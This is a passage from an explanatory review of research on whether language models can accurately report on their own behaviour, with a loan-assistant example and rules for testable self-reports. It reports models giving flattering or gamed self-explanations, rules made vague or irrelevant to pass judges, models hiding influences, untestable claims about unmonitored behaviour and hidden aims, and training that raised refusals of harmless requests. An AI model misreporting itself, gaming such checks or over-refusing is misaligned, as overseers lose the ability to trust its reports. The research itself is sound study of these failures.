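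Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage in either direction with the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on 23,944 claims from CHIVE about whether a prompt edit would change its own behaviour and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other model. On more than 1,300 new claims about each model, the outsider did as well as the model itself. The trained predictors only approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversation but had no training on either model's behaviour.

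Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. The effect may be fragile. Or CHIVE's claims may be so varied that both models must first learn how the target generally behaves, and would need more data before any private information could help. Li and colleagues' results on features are evidence against this second explanation, because the self-trained model's lead was larger when data was scarce. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama had already reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen. But describing a feature is a much narrower task than predicting the effect of any edit to any conversation, so these results don't rule it out. Training one pair of models on both kinds of question, with several amounts of data, would test this more directly.

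Zeng and colleagues also trained models on a wide range of questions about their own behaviour. The models improved, but comparisons between models gave no consistent evidence that the improvement came from privileged access.

### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access without training any models. They studied whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its behavior, then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If any sensible argument for that answer helps the observer equally, the swap should make no difference. The table gives the normalized simulatability gain, which is the share of the observer's possible improvement that the explanations produced.

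| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in all five families, even when the substitute came from a stronger model, but the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the observer's gain therefore came from seeing a good argument for the answer, which another model could write just as well.

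Some of the remaining difference may come from the reasoning trace. A model that reasons before answering can refer to that text when it explains itself, but the outside model never saw it. This can't explain the result for Gemma 3, which doesn't write such a trace. Gemma 3's advantage was the smallest of the five but still larger than chance would produce.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that an outsider couldn't derive from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the outsiders had only given the same answer to one question as the model they replaced, and hadn't studied that model. An outsider trained on thousands of the model's decisions, like those in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, might have closed a gap of two to four points.

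### Why the answer depends on what the model reports

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly, and compared these predictions with ones made from other models' activity on the same question. Over full test sets, the model's own activity had no consistent advantage. But models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% on mathematics, so another model's activity can predict well just because the two models perform similarly.

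When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own internal activity predicted its success on factual questions about 5% better than the other model's activity did, but had no advantage in mathematics. One explanation is that models differ in which facts they have memorised, while any competent reader can see how difficult a calculation is. Because the study measured internal activity, these results show that the information exists inside the model, but not that the model can report it.

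A model's own temperature is a harder case. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and the software applies it after the model has calculated its probabilities. Comșa and Shanahan suggested that a model which correctly judges its temperature from its own writing is introspecting in a limited sense. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them, and announces that they have a fever, when anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

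In one study, two GPT and two Gemini models each wrote a sentence and judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. When the models also judged each other's sentences, they did no better than chance and were no more accurate about their own sentences than about those of other models.

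Models also have trouble reporting their general tendencies. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, Claude Sonnet 4 read a record of another model's behaviour and predicted how that model would behave in other situations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the measured rates, compared with 0.19 when the model made the predictions itself from the same record. Sonnet may simply have been the more capable reader in some cases. But models also predicted no better from their own record than from another model's, even though nearly all the reliable variation in a model's behaviour on some of the evaluations was specific to that model.

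### Similar models and simpler explanations

An advantage may also come from similarity. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an earlier version of Llama and a version tuned to follow instructions described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as it did itself, with scores of 77, so the ability isn't strictly private. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) summarises an earlier paper by Song and colleagues, which argues that models predict similar models better and that every model is most similar to itself. That paper tested models' knowledge of language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements about sentences matched the probabilities it assigned no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

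Similarity doesn't explain everything, because in the earlier experiment on introspective coupling, a copy of the original model explained the changed model's behaviour less accurately than the changed model did, although the two differed only in their recent training. Lindsey thinks that models do predict themselves better, because they can use the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't show any awareness of how they process information. The distinction may not matter much to a bank. A developer can use a copy of the assistant as the outside predictor, and in either case the advice would be to start with the model itself or a close relative when explaining its behaviour.

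Apparent self-knowledge can have an even simpler source: information about the names in the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which models predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal activity. In one test, the label depended on how strongly a model kept to a learned fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B predicted 46% of one set of labels correctly. A simple classifier given only representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50%. The classifier had no access to the model's processing of the full prompt, so the model's score is not evidence of privileged access.

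Singh and colleagues add that even privileged access would not prove introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as its own. Self-simulation wouldn't meet that standard, because a model can run through an answer and report the result without monitoring how it got there.

### Why testing is worthwhile without privileged access

The evidence for privileged access is weakest for the reports that matter most to users, such as which parts of a conversation caused an answer. But a claim that passes a test is useful even if the model has no privileged access. An applicant can rely on an income figure that repeated tests have confirmed, even if the assistant only guessed it.

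The assistant can also make its claim at once, while an outsider may need thousands of examples of its behaviour. Song and colleagues count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less. For a developer with less ambitious aims, a self-report is a good source of claims to test if it is as accurate as an outside analysis that takes much more time and computation. The outside analysis may also need new data after every update to the assistant.

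Testing also helps a developer judge how far to trust reports that no program can check. Karvonen and colleagues treat questions about checkable causes as a trial run for harder ones, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. If a model often misidentifies the phrase that changed its answer, a developer has little reason to believe its account of whether it suspected a test. A good record on checkable causes gives more reason for trust, but only to the extent that the harder questions resemble the checkable ones.

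When a model's self-report can't be checked, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking what AI agents in general would do, because models' answers about themselves were more flattering than their answers about AI agents in general, and no more accurate.

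## Whether testable formats should be required

If untested self-reports deserve little trust, developers could restrict what models are allowed to report. This proposal comes in three strengths, which the loan assistant can illustrate:

- The strict version accepts only testable reports. The assistant may write "I would approve at $52,000", and the bank deletes any other explanation.
- The paired version lets the assistant explain itself freely but requires a testable claim with every explanation.
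- The background version leaves the explanations that applicants read alone. The bank uses testable reports only to train and audit the assistant.

Lenders in the United States already have to give reasons when they refuse credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) compares these legally required "principal reasons" with counterfactual claims. The regulation's sample form lists acceptable reasons, such as "length of employment", which is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how many more years in the job would have been enough. A regulator who wanted testable reasons would have to require lenders to state that number.

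### The case for each version

The argument for strictly requiring testable formats is that explanations can be convincing but false. Madsen and colleagues studied only formats that a program could check, and concluded that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations that can't be checked this way. They chose these formats for research and did not propose banning others.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, propose building models that make the check easy. For importance lists, developers would train the model on texts with missing words. Such texts would then be familiar to the model, so a changed answer would be better evidence that the missing words mattered. A program could also search for the list that does best on the test. Researchers have done this with older, smaller models such as GPT-2.

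The strict version discards useful explanations. In the prediction experiment by Mayne and colleagues, free explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. The strict version therefore makes most sense when software acts on a report that nobody reads, for example when a system releases a program as soon as a coding agent reports that the tests passed.

The paired version keeps the free explanation and adds a testable claim. The loan assistant could describe its concerns about the debt and add, "I would approve this application if the debt were $16,000." Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for models that translate technical explanations into ordinary language, namely a fixed output structure and a verification step. However, a claim that passes its test may make readers trust the untested sentences around it, so the bank should mark which sentence it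 tested.

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) makes a detailed case for using testable reports in training. Perez and Long wanted to know whether a model's self-reports could become evidence about experiences or desires that matter morally. Nobody can check a model's answer to "Do you feel pain?", so they propose training it first on questions whose answers people can check, such as whether it can access the internet, how accurately it answers questions on a topic, and which part of a prompt most influenced its answer. Researchers would leave whole categories of these questions out of training and use them to test the model. If it did well, they would then ask it the questions that nobody can check.

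A model could still answer those questions by repeating what people have written about AI. To measure this, Perez and Long would train a second copy on similar questions that require no self-knowledge. For example, it would learn to answer "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" Suppose the first copy answers "yes" to "Do you have preferences?" 30% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The ratio of 1.5 would suggest that learning about itself had changed the first copy's answer. Perez and Long are not confident that the method would work, and later training experiments support their caution, since they found limited transfer between kinds of report.

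A group at MIT has turned this kind of training into a research programme. Belinda Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, calls a model introspective if its self-descriptions meet three conditions:

- They are accurate.
- They change when the model's behaviour changes, and the behaviour changes when they do.
- Another model with the same resources could not describe it as accurately.

Li imagines a model that diagnoses acid reflux because the user suggested it. If a doctor asks why, an introspective model should report the user's influence. Anyone can ask a follow-up question like this, whereas most tools for examining a model's internals require specialists. Li also hopes that training on explanations researchers can check will improve explanations that are impractical or impossible to check.

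The condition that no other model could do as well is the least certain to hold, because studies disagree about whether models have privileged access. Li also expects researchers to keep using the specialist tools to produce training data and check results, so the programme would still depend on outside tests.

### How many reports to audit

Suppose the bank tests a random 5% of the assistant's reports, and the test catches 80% of the false ones it examines. The bank then catches 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of all false reports. If a false report brings a gain G and detection costs a penalty P, its expected value is G − 0.04P. This is negative only if the penalty is more than 25 times the gain. In general, the penalty deters false reports if:

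P ÷ G > 1 ÷ (share of reports tested × share of false reports the test catches)

| Share tested | Share of false reports the test catches | Overall chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 25 times the gain |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 20 times |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 5 times |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 1.25 times |

Making tests cheaper helps much more than making them more accurate, because even a perfect test helps only a little when 5% of reports are tested. If the assistant writes 100,000 reports a month and each test costs $1.90, about the price of one of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, testing 5% of them costs $9,500 a month. At 19 cents per test, the same budget covers half the reports. Even if the cheaper test catches only 40% of false reports, the penalty needed to deter them falls from 25 times the gain from a false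 report to five times.

This calculation applies to training, where the gain and the penalty are rewards averaged over many reports. It also applies to the company that sells the assistant, which might win customers with flattering reports and lose a contract over false ones. It does not apply to an assistant already in use, because a failed audit doesn't change the assistant unless someone retrains it.

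Large penalties are risky because tests sometimes fail true reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 audited reports are false. The test catches 80 of them, but if it also fails 5% of the 900 true reports, 45 of the 125 failed reports, more than a third, are true. If each failure carried a penalty of 25 times the gain, training could teach the model to claim as little as possible. If tests took fewer resources, penalties could be smaller and the bank could retest all 125 failures before penalising any of them.

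### Running the experiment instead of asking

The simplest objection to requiring testable formats is that if a program can test a claim, it can find the answer without the model's help. Asking a model takes less work than observing it, but is often less accurate. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 of their habits, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's constraints. On average, their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

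The objection is right when there are few possibilities. A program can usually search for the income at which the loan assistant starts to approve. But the number of possible experiments grows quickly. If an application has 18 facts and a tester wants to try five other values for each, there are 90 ways to change one fact and 3,825 ways to change two. At 30 runs each, testing every pair of changes takes almost 115,000 runs. Testing a self-report that names one pair takes only 60, including 30 on the original application.

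A model's claims are worth testing if they are right more often than guesses that take equally little effort, even if the claims are unreliable. In *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, David Demitri Africa (2026) summarises the debate about trained self-explanations similarly, saying they are useful for generating hypotheses but can't yet support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use).

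### Safe and empty claims

A stronger objection is that a model required to make testable claims may learn to make claims that can hardly fail. This happened when Pres and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for stating rules that matched its responses. In early versions of the training, models often reported the principle "be safe" for every kind of request.

To prevent this, they asked the model for "concrete, testable criteria" stating what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions, for each category of request. Eight copies of a judge model, each told to follow a different ethical view, then decided whether a response followed the stated rule. The judges should agree if the rule is precise, so disagreement suggests that it is vague.

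After training, Llama's stated rules predicted its behaviour much better. An outside model read each rule and wrote requests that the rule implied Llama would refuse. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterwards, and it still complied with 99% of the requests that the rules allowed.

But some rules passed by becoming too narrow. One request asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. Llama wrote the policy both before and after training. Its new rule for requests about human control over AI prohibited instructions for hacking credit cards and descriptions of suicide methods, which have nothing to do with the request. All eight judges accepted the match, although they were instructed to reject irrelevant rules.

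The choice of test cases can also let vague rules pass. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with almost every request in the training data, so a vague rule could score as well as a specific one. Pres and colleagues conclude that the data must include both requests the model complies with and requests it refuses.

The best reply to the objection is therefore to require a minimum of content as well as a format. More reports will then fail, as happened when Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest edit instead of any edit. Developers should accept the lower pass rate because it measures knowledge that the easier request doesn't require.

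### Reasons that do not fit the form

A required format may also exclude the most valuable explanations. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a hospital that needed people to type patient data into a computer but accepted only candidates with programming experience. In another case, a recruitment system rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they didn't mention floor-buffing. Few people designing a form would have listed floor-buffing as a possible reason.

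This is a good argument against the strict version but a weaker one against the paired version, which leaves room for unexpected reasons. If a free explanation mentions floor-buffing, a program can add the phrase to rejected applications and check whether the decisions change. The testable claim should also have an "other" field, so the model doesn't have to choose the nearest item on a list.

Formats can also leave out facts that matter to the person acting on the explanation. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a loan applicant learns that she would need $10,000 in savings. She plans to raise her income and save $5,000 a year, but she will be two years older when she reaches the target, and the claim may have been true only at her original age. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals, and a lender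 could also test whether each one still holds after the changes that will happen over time.

Training could extend the problem from explanations to behaviour. Pres and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement between rules and behaviour may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. They found that the model lost little general knowledge in their experiment. But after they trained its behaviour to match its rules, it refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A developer can avoid some of this risk by training only the explanations.

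### Claims about aims and situations nobody can stage

The claims that matter most for safety are often the hardest to test. "I would behave the same way if nobody could monitor me" makes a clear prediction, but to test it, a developer would have to create a situation that the model believed was unmonitored. "I have no aims that I am hiding" doesn't specify a situation that a developer could create to test it.

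Africa expects trained explanations to be more reliable for coding and other harmless behaviour, where researchers can generate plenty of training data, than for deception or scheming. Self-explanations are also not independent, because the part of the system that produces them shares data and internal representations with the part under investigation.

A model's failure to mention a hidden aim is also very weak evidence that it has none, because models can fail to mention even a strong influence in plain view. Eftekharizadeh added an expert's supposed opinion to multiple-choice questions, which made three small models choose a particular wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. None of the four models in the study attributed its answer to the opinion in more than 6.4% of its explanations.

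Some self-reports can be tested even though nobody can confirm them. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) recommends giving a model a message that sounds relevant but has no bearing on the task, such as "calibration complete", and checking whether its self-report changes. A report that doesn't change could still be false, but if the model's stated confidence rises when nothing else has changed, the developer shouldn't rely on that number.

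The best reply is that checkable questions give a model a track record, which Perez and Long hope will extend to uncheckable ones. But a model could describe its loan decisions perfectly and still misreport how it would act without monitoring. A developer should therefore label uncheckable claims as untested and look for other evidence, even if every testable claim has passed.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they support

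Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful and also help people make better decisions and act on them. They keep the faithfulness requirement because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A faithful explanation can still be useless if its readers don't understand it.

Suppose the loan assistant does reject applicants with debts above 40% of income. "I reject when debt exceeds 40% of income" and "I would approve if you paid off $4,000 of your debt" would both pass their tests. The rule is more useful to an engineer, while many applicants would find the $4,000 figure easier to act on, but a pass rate doesn't measure this difference.

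Herrewijnen and colleagues propose, but haven't run, experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, using measures such as accuracy, time and workload. The bank could give different formats to randomly chosen groups of rejected applicants and compare how many later qualify. It should measure the results rather than ask applicants whether the explanation helped, because an explanation can be convincing without being useful.

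### Rules for designing the reports

The objections suggest five rules that apply to any version of the proposal.

The bank should record the claim, the edit, the number of runs and the pass mark before it collects any answers. Eftekharizadeh divided questions into one set for developing a method, another for settling its details and a third for a single final test. A failure on the final test did not permit a new method, because success is not evidence if it comes from trying methods until one passes. For the same reason, the bank should count every attempt the assistant makes at a claim.

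Testable formats should require a minimum of content. A counterfactual claim should name both the edit and the expected answer, and the bank should compare the claim's pass rate with that of an obvious guess. Li gives the example of asking which words matter in "Paris is the capital of…". Any reader can see that "Paris" matters more than "the", so a correct answer isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

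A testable format should allow "I don't know" but score it lower than a correct claim. Perez and Long point out that "I don't know" is the right answer to some questions about a model's own states. Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a false claim loses 3. A model with probability p of being right would score p − 3(1 − p) points on average by making the claim, so it should do so only if p is above 75%. The bank should also publish how often the assistant answers "I don't know", because otherwise the assistant could have a perfect record by never making a claim.

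Developers should keep some kinds of test out of training, because testing on new examples of a familiar kind is not enough. Madsen and colleagues suggest training on counterfactuals alone and then checking whether importance lists and redactions improve too. Perez and Long similarly propose holding back whole categories of questions.

Developers should report failure rates separately for each format. If 2% of 900 claims about past actions and 60% of 100 counterfactual claims fail, the combined failure rate is only 7.8%, which would badly mislead an applicant about to rely on a counterfactual claim. Developers should also give the number of claims tested for each format and list separately the kinds of claim that no test covered.
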